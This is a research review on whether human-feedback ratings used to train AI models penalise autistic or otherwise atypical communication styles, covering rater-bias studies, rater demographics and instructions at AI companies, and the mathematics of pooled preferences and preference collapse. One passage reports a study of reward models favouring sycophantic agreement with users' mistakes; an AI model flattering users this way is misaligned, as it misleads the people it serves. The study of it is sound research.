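Unstated expectations could largely explain the penalty in the three studies of job candidates. Autistic speakers were marked down in text when they had to guess what kind of answer a vague question called for, and marked down less when the question spelled it out. They were rated higher than non-autistic speakers when they had both a clear brief and time to prepare. But this explanation rests on a few small samples, two of which overlap, and it fits less well with the results for the children, who were simply asked to talk about something they loved.

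The strength of the bias also varies between raters. Across all the formats, Boucher and colleagues found more bias among students who expressed more stigma towards autistic people (a correlation of 0.34) and those who rated their own social skills highly (0.31), and less among students with more autistic traits (−0.28). Students whose contact with autistic people had been more positive were also less biased, but having met more autistic people made no difference. In *The influence of interpersonal synchrony and autism on impressions of dyadic interactions*, DeBrabander and colleagues showed short videos to autistic and non-autistic adults. Both groups rated autistic people lower on half of the character traits, though autistic raters distinguished less between autistic and non-autistic people when asked whom they would like to spend time with.

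### Emails

An assistant's answer is closer to an email than to a transcript of speech. In *Electronic communication in autism spectrum conditions*, Livingston, Ashwin and Shah (2020) compared how autistic and non-autistic research volunteers replied to identical invitations. The autistic volunteers tended to leave out pleasantries and preamble but kept formal address, such as "Dear Dr". They corrected the researchers' grammar and reported broken links. Some gave their arrival time as 14:08 or described a location by map coordinates.

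These emails are atypical expression in written form, and much of what is unusual about them is useful. Someone waiting at a reception desk might be glad to know that a visitor will arrive at 14:08. Livingston and colleagues' autistic students reported that other people misread their messages, and the researchers spent much of their support time helping students write and answer emails. This suggests that readers penalise atypical emails, but the researchers call their observations "largely anecdotal" and did not ask anyone to rate the emails. They add that a proper study is hard to run because people who have agreed to let researchers analyse their emails will probably write them differently.

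### What a diagnosis does to ratings

Raters in the transcript experiments did not know who was autistic. Observers who do know often judge autistic people more favorably. In *Disclosing an autism diagnosis improves ratings of candidate performance in employment interviews*, the researchers showed each rater a video of one of 14 autistic candidates. Some raters heard nothing about autism, some learned that the candidate had a diagnosis, and some also read a short explanation of how autistic people may communicate. Disclosure raised the ratings, but the explanation did not raise them further, according to May, Whelpley and colleagues (2025) in *How Long Does it Last?*.

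*Neuro-identity mixing impacts linguistic accommodation and regularisation*, by Fletcher, Culbertson and Rabagliati, cites a 2019 experiment by Sasson and Morrison in which non-autistic people received higher ratings when the researchers wrongly described them as autistic. Autistic people with the correct label still scored below these mislabelled people, according to the review in *Participants Over-Estimate How Helpful They Are in a Two-Player Game Scenario*. So observers made some allowance for the diagnosis but still reacted to the behaviour. The label also seems to help only when there is some behaviour for it to explain. In *Focusing on what matters* (2025), disclosure helped only the candidate who came across as autistic.

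May and colleagues combined disclosure with about half an hour of training. Their 301 participants watched two videos in which autistic people described their experiences. Two weeks or two months later, the participants judged the same recorded candidates that Whelpley and May had used. They were as willing to hire the autistic candidates as the others, but still found them more awkward. Because all the participants were trained and all the candidates were labelled, the experiment can't separate the effect of training from that of disclosure. The evidence of improvement comes from comparison with the untrained students in the earlier study. May and colleagues also warn that disclosure can backfire when the observer knows little about autism.

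These results complicate the idea that raters hold a medical view. Observers who knew of no diagnosis put unusual behaviour down to personality and thought the person awkward or unlikeable. Once they had a diagnosis to explain it, they became more generous. Their higher scores could mean that they accepted the behaviour as a difference or that they excused it as a symptom. Someone rating an AI answer has no diagnosis to consider. If they dislike a blunt answer, they are more likely to think it rude than disordered.

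### Do mixed pairs misunderstand each other?

If autistic and non-autistic people misunderstand each other, as Milton's double empathy thesis holds, a mostly non-autistic group of raters might mark down an answer because they misread it. The best-known test of the thesis resembles the game of Telephone. One person hears a story and retells it to a second, who retells it to a third, and the researchers count how many details remain.

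Catherine Crompton and colleagues first ran this experiment in 2020 with 72 adults. A third were in all-autistic chains, a third in all-non-autistic chains, and a third in chains that alternated autistic and non-autistic people. Autistic chains preserved the story as well as non-autistic ones. Mixed chains lost details faster, and people in them reported less rapport (how well they got on with their partner). The result fitted the thesis very well, because it pointed to the mixing of the two groups, rather than to autistic people, as the source of the difficulty.

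A larger study did not replicate the main result. Crompton, Foster and colleagues (2025), in *Information transfer within and between autistic and non-autistic people*, recruited 311 adults in Edinburgh, Nottingham and Dallas and registered their predictions in advance. In chains of six, participants passed on a fictional story and a factual passage, each scored out of 30. Mixed chains did no worse than the others. For the story, the data were about 8 times as likely under a model that ignored chain type as under one that included it. For the factual passage, they were about 125 times as likely. Autistic chains again did as well as non-autistic ones overall. They lost details of the fictional story slightly faster, but the researchers had not predicted this difference, and it only just reached significance.

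Rapport followed a different pattern than in 2020. On a scale of 0 to 500, people retelling a passage in non-autistic chains rated rapport about 36 points higher than those in mixed chains and about 33 points higher than those in autistic chains. That looks more like an advantage for non-autistic pairs than a drop in rapport from mixing autistic and non-autistic people. Listeners who knew whether their partner was autistic rated rapport about 20 points higher than listeners who did not.

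The 2020 result is no longer good evidence that mixed pairs pass on less information, because a larger and better-designed study found no such effect. There could still be an effect. Crompton and colleagues suggest that the larger study's more varied sample may have hidden it, since people also differed in age, gender and ethnicity. Younger autistic participants may also have been masking, and retelling a passage is a narrow task that leaves less room for confusion than real conversation.

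The replication undermines the idea that raters mark answers down because they misunderstand them. It leaves open whether they mark them down for being unpleasant to read, since a rater can understand a blunt answer and still dislike it. The rapport scores can't settle that, because people in the same room respond to much more than words. *Social motor synchrony and interactive rapport in autistic, non-autistic, and mixed-neurotype dyads* (2025) cites work in which mixed pairs shared less eye contact and reported less rapport, while autistic pairs shared little eye contact and got on well.

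Fletcher and colleagues tested how far people would adopt a partner's language habit without seeing a face or hearing a voice. They taught participants a tiny artificial language on a screen. The word for a pig was "oinko", and an optional marker for single animals appeared a third of the time. Participants then took turns describing pictures with a partner, actually a computer program, that always used the marker. Before describing the pictures, they read a short profile in which the partner mentioned either being autistic or having pets. The analysis covered about 160 people, half of them autistic.

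Both autistic and non-autistic participants picked up the habit. When their partner seemed to be from the other group, they probably picked it up slightly less, and the evidence was clearer that they dropped it afterwards. The first effect was stronger among autistic participants, whereas the double empathy thesis would suggest an equal effect in both groups. The study's design may partly explain the difference, because an autistic participant's "different" partner had said nothing about autism, while a non-autistic participant's had said they were autistic.

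The program used the marker the same way with everyone, so its style can't explain the difference. People's beliefs about the author changed how they responded to identical text. Raters comparing two AI answers normally believe the same thing about who wrote each one, so this kind of effect wouldn't lead them to prefer one over the other.

### Someone comparing two AI answers

None of these experiments asked people to compare AI answers, and none varied only how directly the same information was expressed, so any prediction about raters is an inference. Raters would probably modestly prefer the softer of two answers that give the same information. The employment professionals who read interview transcripts rated autistic people lower on likeability and ease of working together, and a rater who finds two answers equally correct may well choose between them on similar impressions.

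Even a small gap in ratings can affect a choice between two texts. With the gap found in the ten-second transcripts, 0.29 standard deviations, a text from the favoured group would be preferred to one from the other group about 58% of the time. With the gap found in the job interviews, 1.03 standard deviations, this rises to about 77%. In Whelpley and May's prepared speeches the gap was reversed, which would put the figure below 50%, so even the direction of the effect is uncertain.

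Raters are probably less likely to choose a literal answer to a vague request, since autistic interviewees did worst when they had to guess what the questioner wanted. Some of that penalty would be fair, because an answer that misses what the user needed is worse. Raters may also care less about likeability than employers do, because they are choosing a piece of text and won't have to work with its author. How much they care will depend partly on what the developer tells them to look for.

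## Who gives the ratings, and what are they told to reward?

Developers can try to keep a shared dislike of blunt or literal writing out of their ratings by recruiting enough raters who don't share it, or by telling raters to ignore it. In 2022 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google each published a fairly detailed account of how they had collected ratings for an early assistant, with some figures on who the raters were and extracts from their instructions.

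### Did anyone ask the raters about disability?

In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI wrote that a model's raters should include members of the groups it will affect. For a general-purpose assistant, those groups include disabled people.

Two years later OpenAI trained InstructGPT, the direct predecessor of ChatGPT, on the ratings of about 40 contractors. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), Ouyang, Wu and colleagues report an anonymous survey that 19 of the contractors answered. It covered gender, ethnicity, nationality, age and education, but not disability, so we can't tell from it whether any of them was neurodivergent. About three quarters of the 19 were under 35, nearly nine in ten had a degree, and Filipinos and Bangladeshis each outnumbered Americans. Ideas of what sounds rude differ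 between countries, so any norm about tone that these raters shared was not simply an American one.

Anthropic did ask about disability in a survey of its workers. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), by Bai and colleagues, describes two groups. About 30 "select" workers regularly received the high-priority tasks, while a larger group mostly did red teaming, trying to provoke a model into harmful answers. None of the 28 select workers who answered the survey reported a cognitive difficulty, and one of 115 workers in the larger group did. Anthropic's *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022) gives matching counts for 115 workers, so the two papers almost certainly describe the same survey.

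A count of zero is weak evidence. If 3% of adults have ADHD, a random group of 28 would include nobody with ADHD about 43% of the time. The survey's wording is a bigger problem. It drew on US census categories and listed difficulties with hearing, vision, cognition, walking and self-care. An autistic worker who communicates differently but has no trouble with everyday tasks could reasonably have ticked "None", especially if they held the neurodiversity view.

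Google surveyed people who worked on LaMDA, a chatbot that came before ChatGPT. *LaMDA* (2022) reports cognitive difficulties in one category with deafness, mental health difficulties and several other conditions, possibly to protect privacy, so neurodivergent raters can't be picked out.

The share of raters who report a disability depends heavily on what the survey asks. *STAR* (2024) describes a later red-teaming project whose US testers and annotators could report anxiety and depression as well as difficulties with cognition or communication. Only 46% said they had no disability, compared with 92% of Anthropic's larger group.

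| People surveyed | How the survey treated disability | Answers closest to neurodivergence |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 19 contractors | No question | None recorded |
| Anthropic, 28 select workers | Separate kinds of difficulty | No cognitive difficulties |
| Anthropic, 115 other workers | Separate kinds of difficulty | 1 cognitive difficulty |
| Google, people who held conversations with LaMDA | One combined category | 12% with any disability |
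| Google, people who labelled LaMDA's answers for safety | Mostly one combined category | 15% in that category |
| *STAR*, testers and annotators | Separate categories | 16% cognition, 3.5% communication |

None of these surveys counted autistic people, although doing so is easy enough. *Cold, Calculated, and Condescending* (2024), a study of how disabled people and AI systems identify ableism, recorded 46 autistic people among its 170 disabled participants. Even that study put attention deficits in a broad category of psychological disorders. *Tailored to you* (2026), a 992-participant study of personalised language models, groups long-term health conditions and disabilities under one heading in its demographic table.

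To learn whether neurodivergent raters judge answers differently, researchers have to link each person's ratings to their answers about themselves. A better count alone would not show this. Anthropic's red-teaming researchers say they could not examine the effect of demographics because they had collected that information anonymously. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024), researchers recruited 1,500 people, including samples that match the UK and US censuses, and linked every rating to a detailed profile under a pseudonym.

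There is some evidence that a rater's identity can affect their ratings. For conversations that might harm a particular group, *STAR* tried to recruit annotators from that group, on the grounds that lived experience helps people recognise harm. These annotators judged that the chatbot had broken a rule in 45% of conversations, compared with 38% for other annotators. The gap was larger for hate speech (50% and 40%) and not significant for stereotypes. But *STAR* matched annotators by race and gender only, though it also asked about disability. The annotators were also judging whether an answer broke a safety rule, so their differences over hate speech don't show that autistic and non-autistic raters would disagree about tone.

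### How the companies chose their raters

OpenAI and Anthropic both screened their raters in ways that could have unintentionally excluded neurodivergent people. OpenAI checked whether candidates ranked several answers to the same request as its researchers did, and whether they flagged the same passages as sensitive. It used a soft cutoff of 75% agreement for both comparisons (Ouyang et al.). It also graded answers that candidates wrote to delicate requests.

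The ranking test favoured candidates who shared the researchers' taste. A candidate who preferred plain answers would have lost marks wherever the researchers preferred gentle ones. The number of marks lost would depend on how often the answers differed in tone, which the paper does not report. Much of the disagreement was probably about mistakes and irrelevance, since these early models often gave wrong or irrelevant answers.

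At Anthropic, by contrast, Bai and colleagues looked at how workers wrote rather than selecting them for agreement with the company's researchers. On average, the workers agreed with those researchers only about 63% of the time. Bai and colleagues guessed that people who wrote well and had more interesting discussions with the model would also be better judges of its answers. They identified the roughly 20 workers who had produced about 80% of the data, then assessed them mainly on the sophistication and variety of their conversations.

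This allowed unusual opinions about answers but not unusual conversation. A dyslexic worker might have done badly in a spot-check of writing, and an autistic worker who kept returning to one favourite subject might have scored low for variety. It is not known whether anyone lost work for these reasons. Anthropic's view about good writers is only a plausible guess, and the researchers chose the test partly because it was easy to carry out.

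Ouyang and colleagues say that, for legal reasons, OpenAI could not hire contractors on demographic criteria, so it could not simply recruit a balanced group. It asked candidates which topics or cultural groups they felt comfortable judging sensitive speech about, and used the answers to help choose contractors. A candidate could have mentioned disability, but the question was about recognising offensive speech, not about which styles of answer suit different people.

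### Votes from ordinary users

Once ChatGPT was widely used, its users could rate answers too. Mockaitytė, citing a study by Barman and colleagues, describes three ways to do this. Users in 193 countries could give an answer a thumbs up or down. They sometimes saw two answers and chose one. After asking for a new answer, they could mark it as better, worse or about the same.

This pool is much broader than 40 contractors, and it must include many neurodivergent people. Users also have an advantage over hired raters because they judge answers to their own questions, whereas a contractor has to imagine what a panicking presenter needs.

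A thumbs down does not record whether the user disliked the tone or found a mistake. The existence of the button also does not show how much its votes count in training, or whether the people who press it resemble those who don't. Users who have given up on an assistant because its answers are tiring to read no longer vote.

The companies also became less open about hired raters. In her June 2025 review, Mockaitytė found that OpenAI had withheld the details of GPT-4's training, citing competition and safety. She found no rater demographics in Anthropic's documentation for Claude 3, and no information on whether the company's pool of workers had changed by Claude 2. For those models, the claim that neurotypical raters dominated is a reasonable guess from population figures, but the companies' documents contain no evidence for or against it.

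### What the instructions reward

The critical disability theorists' questions about who has to adapt and whose comfort counts as success also apply to rating instructions. These instructions differ in whether they make the assistant adapt to the particular user or to a general idea of pleasant conversation.

Accuracy doesn't depend on social style. For one LaMDA task, Google told raters to check every factual claim with a search tool and to fail any answer that contained an error. A blunt answer about opening hours would pass if the hours were right.

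Accuracy is less neutral when the subject is autism. The same instructions told raters to reject information that was not the "general consensus based on Search", and much of what people publish about autism describes deficits. *LaMDA* includes a conversation in which someone asks what autism involves. The version of the model trained for accuracy replied, "There are many things the child will be delayed in," although nobody had mentioned a child. The version without that training listed problems with communication, social interaction and intellectual function. This is a single example, and the conversation had already called autism a developmental disorder, but it shows how a medical view could enter through a criterion unrelated to tone.

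Other LaMDA criteria assume a social style. Raters had to mark a reply as interesting if it would catch someone's attention or was insightful, unexpected or witty, and as not interesting if it was "monotonous and predictable". This standard suits a listener who bores easily. Someone who finds surprises tiring might prefer predictable replies, but the instructions left no way to record that. Raters also judged whether a reply was specific. The example reply to "I love tennis" was an enthusiastic remark about Roger Federer, though a dry fact about tennis would also have met the rule.

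Anthropic told its workers that the assistant should "always" be polite and friendly, which also sets one style for everybody. But its detailed instructions put just as much emphasis on directness, which many critics want. In one example, a user asks how to introduce a new dog to a cat, and the assistant replies that the pets sound really cute and asks for a description. Anthropic comments that this is friendly but indirect, because the assistant doesn't need a description to start helping. Elsewhere in the instructions, Anthropic warns against "unnecessary chatter" and says that someone who asks for something practical just wants a concise response.

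According to the same instructions, helping with a difficult personal situation "might involve showing empathy and understanding". This rule is fairly careful, since it ties empathy to the request and uses the word "might". But it doesn't cover requests that are both personal and practical, like the panicking presenter's. The worker has to decide which kind of request it is, and will probably fall back on convention. Bai and colleagues wanted this to some extent, since they generally let workers use their own intuitions about what was helpful.

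OpenAI also relied on raters' taste in close cases, telling them to ask which answer they would rather receive from "a customer assistant who is trying to help you". Customer service has strong conventions, such as a greeting, an apology and a cheerful sign-off, so an answer without them could look wrong for the role. Raters could also flag an answer as inappropriate for a customer assistant. But they were asked for their own preference, so an autistic rater who prefers a bare answer could follow the instruction by choosing it. The effect of such an instruction therefore depends on who the raters are.

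OpenAI's raters had to reward answers to the question users "meant to ask, even if they mis-asked it". This helps people whose questions come out jumbled or misspelt, but it could work against a very literal person who asked exactly what they meant and gets an answer to a more usual question. Raters also had to reward requests for clarification when an instruction was too confusing, which partly guards against this. They had to mark down rambling and invented context. Applied strictly, the rule against invented context would count against an assistant that guessed at a diagnosis from the way someone wrote.

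The instruction most likely to make raters flag atypical expression comes from a separate OpenAI task, used to evaluate models and not to train them. Raters read the opening of a sentence and a model's continuation, then scored both for toxicity, which the instructions define as "rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable text". They gave one point out of two to text that "could be considered toxic by some people", so the plain email about a wrong figure could score a point because some colleagues would take offence. But the task was designed for insults and explicit content, and most raters would probably have given a plain correction zero.

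Google's safety rules for LaMDA contain the clearest passage against a medical view. They list disability as a sensitive characteristic and prohibit claims that a group is mentally "inferior, deficient, or diseased". An assistant would break this rule by calling autistic people defective, but not by politely suggesting a friendlier tone.

Disabled people have objected to advice of that second kind. For *DisaBench* (2026), a framework for testing whether models harm disabled people, researchers held workshops with over 100 disabled participants, who identified being told to mask one's disability as one of the harms. An answer that kindly advised an autistic user to make more eye contact could still do well on every criterion above, since it could be accurate, polite, concise and interesting. The framework is for evaluating models, and it doesn't show that any company rewards or penalises such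 advice in training.

Raters sometimes judged how an assistant changed other people's writing. Of about 48,000 prompts that Ouyang and colleagues sorted by type, roughly 3,200 asked for a rewrite. Anthropic suggested that its select workers ask the model to "make this angry curse-word filled email friendly". The friendlier version is right in that case because the user asked for it. The instructions don't call for making the text friendlier when a user only wants the spelling fixed, and a rater who followed them carefully would mark down a response that did so.

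The Anthropic and OpenAI texts are excerpts, so raters worked from more than these texts. OpenAI also revised its instructions during the project. The long OpenAI excerpt comes from its final evaluations, which ranked truthfulness and harmlessness above helpfulness. While collecting training data, OpenAI had put helpfulness to the user first, which gives more weight to the criteria on which taste matters most.

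More recent guidance comes from Anthropic's constitution, which can be used for work that raters once did, and from OpenAI's Model Spec, a public description of how the company wants its models to behave. The instructions from 2022 show how a norm about expression could have entered the ratings, but they are poor evidence of what either company rewards now.

### What makers of human-like AI thought sounded human

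People who build AI systems decide what to ask of raters, so their ideas about good communication matter. For *I Hadn't Thought About That*, Rizvi, Bolds and colleagues (2025) interviewed 16 researchers, designers and engineers in the United States who had worked on chatbots, robots and other systems that imitate human behaviour. Two of the 16 were neurodivergent. Each person completed two surveys and gave two interviews of 30 to 45 minutes. One interview was about a recent project, and the other covered diversity and disability and included office scenes in which a colleague behaved in ways common among autistic people or people with ADHD.

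The researchers asked which traits participants had built into their systems to make them seem human. Ten participants mentioned personalisation, such as imitating a friend or relative, and seven mentioned natural language. Six wanted a serious, professional tone and six wanted simplicity. Only three named compassion, three encouragement, and two expressing emotion through voice or face.

These counts don't fully support the paper's conclusion that participants clearly preferred neurotypical standards. A serious tone and few unnecessary features are close to what Rizvi and colleagues say many autistic users want. The evidence for a neurotypical preference comes more from what individual participants said when they described failure. The most common complaint was that a system seemed "uncanny", often because of how it communicated or showed emotion. One participant thought communication by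 text alone was "overly robotic". Another replaced a numerical scale with words because numbers felt unnatural, and a third worried that monotonous advice would make a bot seem less human. That last worry closely resembles LaMDA's rule about monotonous replies.

Rizvi and colleagues point out that people also call autistic people robotic, and that many autistic people prefer text. They argue that designers who treat such traits as inhuman reinforce the stereotype. But the participants were talking about machines, not colleagues. The interviews show that descriptions of machines and of autistic people overlap, but not that the stereotype caused the design choices or that the designs changed how anyone sees autistic people.

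A few remarks expressed more than personal preference. One participant proposed "extra persuasive intervention tools" for neurodivergent people who "suffer from a lack of motivation". Another said such people needed motivational behaviour from a robot to keep them engaged. Neither had studied what neurodivergent users needed, and both put the problem in the user and offered technology as the remedy, which is effectively the medical model.

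Inattention was much more common than views like these. Twelve of the 16 participants had not considered the specific needs of neurodivergent users, although several had accommodated blind or colour-blind users. Twelve also believed their work would not influence how users or other developers think about human communication. One participant had left humour out of a system because neurodivergent users might misread it, although an option to turn it off would have let them decide. Another had designed for neurodivergent people and found them unusually appreciative, which the participant thought was because designers so often ignore them.

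The study's sixteen participants, recruited partly through the researchers' own networks, can't represent the industry. The study also doesn't report whether any of them had written instructions for raters or worked on a leading assistant. Its most useful result for the claim about ratings is that a medical view rarely came up, and that participants more often had not thought about neurodivergent users at all. If the people who write rating instructions are similar, a norm about expression would mostly end up in the ratings because nobody had thought to exclude it.

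## How can a majority taste become a rule for every user?

The developer pools the choices of raters who prefer bare answers with everyone else's and trains one reward model on the result. If the other raters lean even moderately towards warmth, the finished assistant can give warm answers almost every time, including to people who would have chosen the bare one. This can happen even if no rater thinks badly of plain speech.

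### From choices to scores

The usual formula for turning comparisons into scores is the Bradley–Terry model, named after two statisticians who published it in 1952. It assumes that every answer to a request has a score, called its reward. The chance that a rater picks answer A over answer B depends only on the difference between the two rewards:

chance that A beats B = 1 / (1 + e^−(reward of A − reward of B))

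This is a logistic function, an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 1. If the rewards are equal, raters pick A half the time. If A's reward is higher by 1, they pick A about 73% of the time, and if it is higher by 2, about 88%. Training infers the rewards from the choices. If raters pick A in a share *p* of comparisons, the best-fitting gap between the two rewards is ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)), the natural logarithm of the odds.

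The formula has no term for the rater. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that this treats raters as interchangeable and their disagreements as random error around one shared standard. The reward also doesn't record why a rater chose a response, so a liking for warmth and a medical view of plain speech would produce the same number.

### A worked example

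In an invented example, raters compare a warm answer and a plain answer that contain the same information. Nine in ten raters pick the warm answer 70% of the time, and the rest pick it 20% of the time. When the developer pools the choices, the warm answer wins 65% of the time (0.9 × 70% + 0.1 × 20%), so its reward is higher than the plain answer's by ln(0.65 / 0.35), or 0.62.

Preference tuning then looks for the assistant that earns the highest average reward, minus a penalty for moving away from the starting model. Developers include the penalty because an assistant that chases reward without limit can drift into strange text that the reward model happens to overrate. They measure the movement with a quantity called the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, so this is known as a KL penalty. For two answers, the best solution is:

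odds of the warm answer after tuning = odds before tuning × e^(reward gap / penalty)

If the starting model is equally likely to give either answer, the odds before tuning are 1. With a penalty of 0.2, tuning multiplies those odds by e^(0.62 / 0.2), or about 22. The assistant then gives the warm answer about 96% of the time to everyone who sends that request.

An obvious remedy is to give the minority's ratings more weight, assuming a developer could identify those raters. If their ratings carry half the total weight, the pooled rate falls to 45% and the warm answer appears about 27% of the time. The nine in ten users who usually prefer the warm answer then mostly get the plain one. The more frequent answer switches from warm to plain when the minority has 40% of the weight, which puts the pooled rate at exactly 50%.

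| How the developer trains the assistant | Warm answers to majority users | Warm answers to minority users |
|---|---|---|
| Pools the ratings as collected | 96% | 96% |
| Gives the minority half the weight | 27% | 27% |
| Pools the ratings but raises the penalty to 1 | 65% | 65% |
| Uses a separate reward for each group | 99% | 0.1% |

Reweighting changes which style users get, but both groups still get the same one. Only a reward that depends on the user can serve both. Even then, tuning exaggerates each group's taste. Majority raters picked the plain answer 30% of the time, perhaps when they were in a hurry, but majority users would get it only about 1% of the time.

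### What the reward model isn't told

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) defines hidden context as anything that affects a rater's choice but is not an input to the reward model. Examples include the rater's identity and the instructions the rater was following.

They proved that when ratings depend on context the model can't see, a Bradley–Terry reward model ranks answers by their Borda count, which is an answer's average chance of beating the other answers. With only two answers, the one that wins more comparisons ranks first, but with three or more, an answer can rank above another that most raters prefer to it.

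Suppose there is also a mixed answer, which opens with one kind sentence and then gives instructions. Six in ten raters rank the answers warm, mixed, plain, and the other four rank them mixed, plain, warm. Most raters prefer the warm answer to the mixed one, but the mixed answer gets the higher reward. It beats the warm answer 40% of the time and the plain one every time, so its Borda count is 70%. The warm answer beats each of the others 60% of the time, so its count is 60%.

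Pooling can therefore protect a minority from an answer it dislikes, if there is a compromise the majority can accept. Halpern and colleagues describe the usual criticism of this rule, that it can favour bland answers over distinctive ones that some people love and others hate. A very plain answer could easily be distinctive in this way.

The result also depends on which answers the developer shows raters. If the developer adds three near-copies of the warm answer to the example, and raters are indifferent between the copies, each warm version has a Borda count of 54% and the mixed answer has 52%. The warm style now wins, although no rater has changed their mind. Halpern and colleagues warn that language models readily produce clusters of near-identical answers. If a model already writes mostly warm answers, the comparisons could favour warmth for that reason alone.

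Comparisons also don't record how much a choice matters. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine an assistant that helps American students apply to college. Most of its users come from well-off families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, which helps low-income students. When the developer trains on their ratings, the assistant mentions the grant less. Most users gain slightly, while poorer students lose information they need to pay for college.

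Something similar could happen with tone. If three sentences of sympathy make a user with ADHD give up before reaching the advice, that user's vote counts the same as the vote of someone who finds the sympathy mildly pleasant. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that no method can always recover the average benefit of each answer from comparisons alone, however many there are. They also caution that serving whoever has the most extreme preferences could be dangerous, so a developer who could measure how strongly users feel would still have to decide how much that should count.

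A developer can at least look for signs of hidden context. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models that give each answer a range of scores instead of one. They used Anthropic's ratings, with half the comparisons about helpfulness and half about harmlessness. In one version of the method, the text of the answers accounted for 89% of the variation in scores when the model learned only from helpfulness ratings, 77% when it learned only from harmlessness ratings, and 53% when it learned from both. The drop revealed the disagreement even though the model had no labels for which instruction each rater had followed. One in ten raters with a different taste in tone would probably be much harder to detect than an even mix of two instructions.

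### Preference collapse

In the worked example, tuning accounts for most of the change from 65% to 96%. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) describe a starker case in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*. If 51% of raters prefer one answer and the developer applies no penalty, the best-scoring assistant gives that answer every time. They call it preference collapse when a tuned assistant practically ignores what the minority prefers.

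When there are two possible answers, tuning reproduces the raters' split if the penalty is 1 and the starting model gives each answer half the time. Neither condition is typical. If the starting model gave the warm answer 90% of the time, a penalty of 1 would raise that to about 94%, although only 65% of ratings favoured it.

Xiao and colleagues generated pairs of answers and compared how likely two small starting models, Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B, were to write each one. Often the model was almost certain to write one rather than the other, while the reward model's preferences were more balanced. This matters for the claim about ratings because the most complete collapse comes from the starting model. But the result doesn't show that models start out strongly inclined to be warm, because the researchers compared particular texts rather than styles. They also suspect that differences in length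 caused much of the imbalance, since each additional word makes a text less probable.

They also designed a form of tuning meant to preserve the split among raters. It reduced the mismatch between the assistant and the reward model by 29% on one model and 41% on the other. In the worked example, even perfect tuning of this kind would have the assistant give plain answers 35% of the time at random, rather than to the people who want them.

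Developers sometimes make the majority look larger than it is before training starts. Halpern and colleagues report that many developers take a majority vote on each pair and discard how the raters split. If five raters drawn from the example's pool voted on each pair, the warm answer would win about 76% of the majority votes, compared with 65% of individual votes. After tuning with the same penalty, the model would give the warm answer more than 99% of the time.

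These calculations assume unlimited ratings and perfectly optimized tuning, and real training has neither. Research on flattery gives some experimental support for the basic mechanism. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) used factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer. For each question, they generated 64 replies that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, then scored them with publicly available reward models. The agreeing replies scored higher on average for roughly 30 to 40% of the questions.

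They then had a model write several replies to each question and kept the one with the highest reward. Choosing from more replies increased agreement where the reward favoured it and reduced agreement where the reward favoured correction, so the reward gap predicted the direction of the change. They studied agreement with mistakes, not warmth, but their mathematics applies to any feature of an answer that the reward favours.

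### When the effect would not arise

Pooling ratings harms a minority only if groups of raters have different tastes. If every rater picked the warm answer 65% of the time, the assistant would still give it 96% of the time, but no group would be worse served than another. The pooled comparisons would look the same as they would if a majority and a minority had different tastes. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) cites a proof that choices between pairs can't reveal hidden types of rater, and that developers need rankings of at least three answers to find them. Pooling is also fairly harmless when raters differ only through haste or mood. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that if such errors affect all answers alike, the rewards still rank the answers by average benefit.

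Weak tuning limits the effect too. With a penalty of 5, the warm answer in the example would appear only 53% of the time. Developers can also limit the effect by stopping tuning early. If the starting model already gives one of the two answers almost every time, tuning at ordinary strength can't change much, so whatever norm the model follows must have come from somewhere else.

The effect would also be smaller if requests showed what users want. A reward model scores an answer together with the request, so it can learn to score a short answer higher when the user writes "no pep talk, just the steps". Writing style might be a subtler cue. Anthropic's workers wrote their own messages, so if those who liked plain answers also wrote plainly, the reward model could have learned to score plain answers higher when the message was plain. It could equally have learned to treat a curt message as a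 sign that the user is upset and needs more sympathy.

Some researchers want the reward to depend explicitly on the user. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) argues that pooling preferences is especially bad for people with several unusual tastes. Someone in the minority on formality, detail and communication style gets an assistant that is wrong for them on all three. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) describes a reward model intended to infer a new person's taste from a few of their choices.

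A few choices may not be enough to learn a person's taste. In *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) analysed the ratings and rater profiles in PRISM. A model with no personal information correctly predicted which of two answers a person would rate higher 65.8% of the time. Adding information about that person, typically from about six conversations, improved this by at most 0.13 percentage points. Comments asking for shorter or longer answers were among the most useful information, and were more useful than people's ratings of how much they valued general qualities such as helpfulness.

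### Which styles do ratings reward?

A style can become a norm if raters lean towards it across many kinds of request. Length is a good candidate because it is a feature of every answer. A reward model that has learned to favour longer answers can score them higher whether the user wants a recipe, a bug fix or help with panic about a presentation.

Chen and colleagues found that length had the strongest association with ratings of any feature they measured. They compared answers to the same request, which participants had scored from 1 to 100, and controlled for which model wrote each one. An answer one standard deviation longer than the alternatives scored 5.6 points higher. Lists and headings raised the score by 1.9 points, and refusals or disclaimers lowered it by 2.1. Phrases expressing caution made almost no difference. But the median answer was only 57 words, so these raters may have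 been rejecting answers with too little detail, and might not have wanted the much longer ones that assistants can write.

Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Feedback Forensics*, studied 10,000 conversations from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare answers from different models. They had an AI model label which answer in each pair showed more of a given trait, then checked which traits were associated with winning. Structured formatting and wordiness had the strongest association with winning, followed by factual correctness, examples and confident statements. Answers that were concise or evasive, or that admitted uncertainty, did worse.

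These preferences only partly fit the claim that ratings favour neurotypical communication. A preference for long answers disadvantages readers who want concise ones, but clear structure could help readers who struggle with dense paragraphs. The raters also seem to have disliked brevity more than directness, since they preferred confident, unevasive statements, which are part of what people usually mean by directness.

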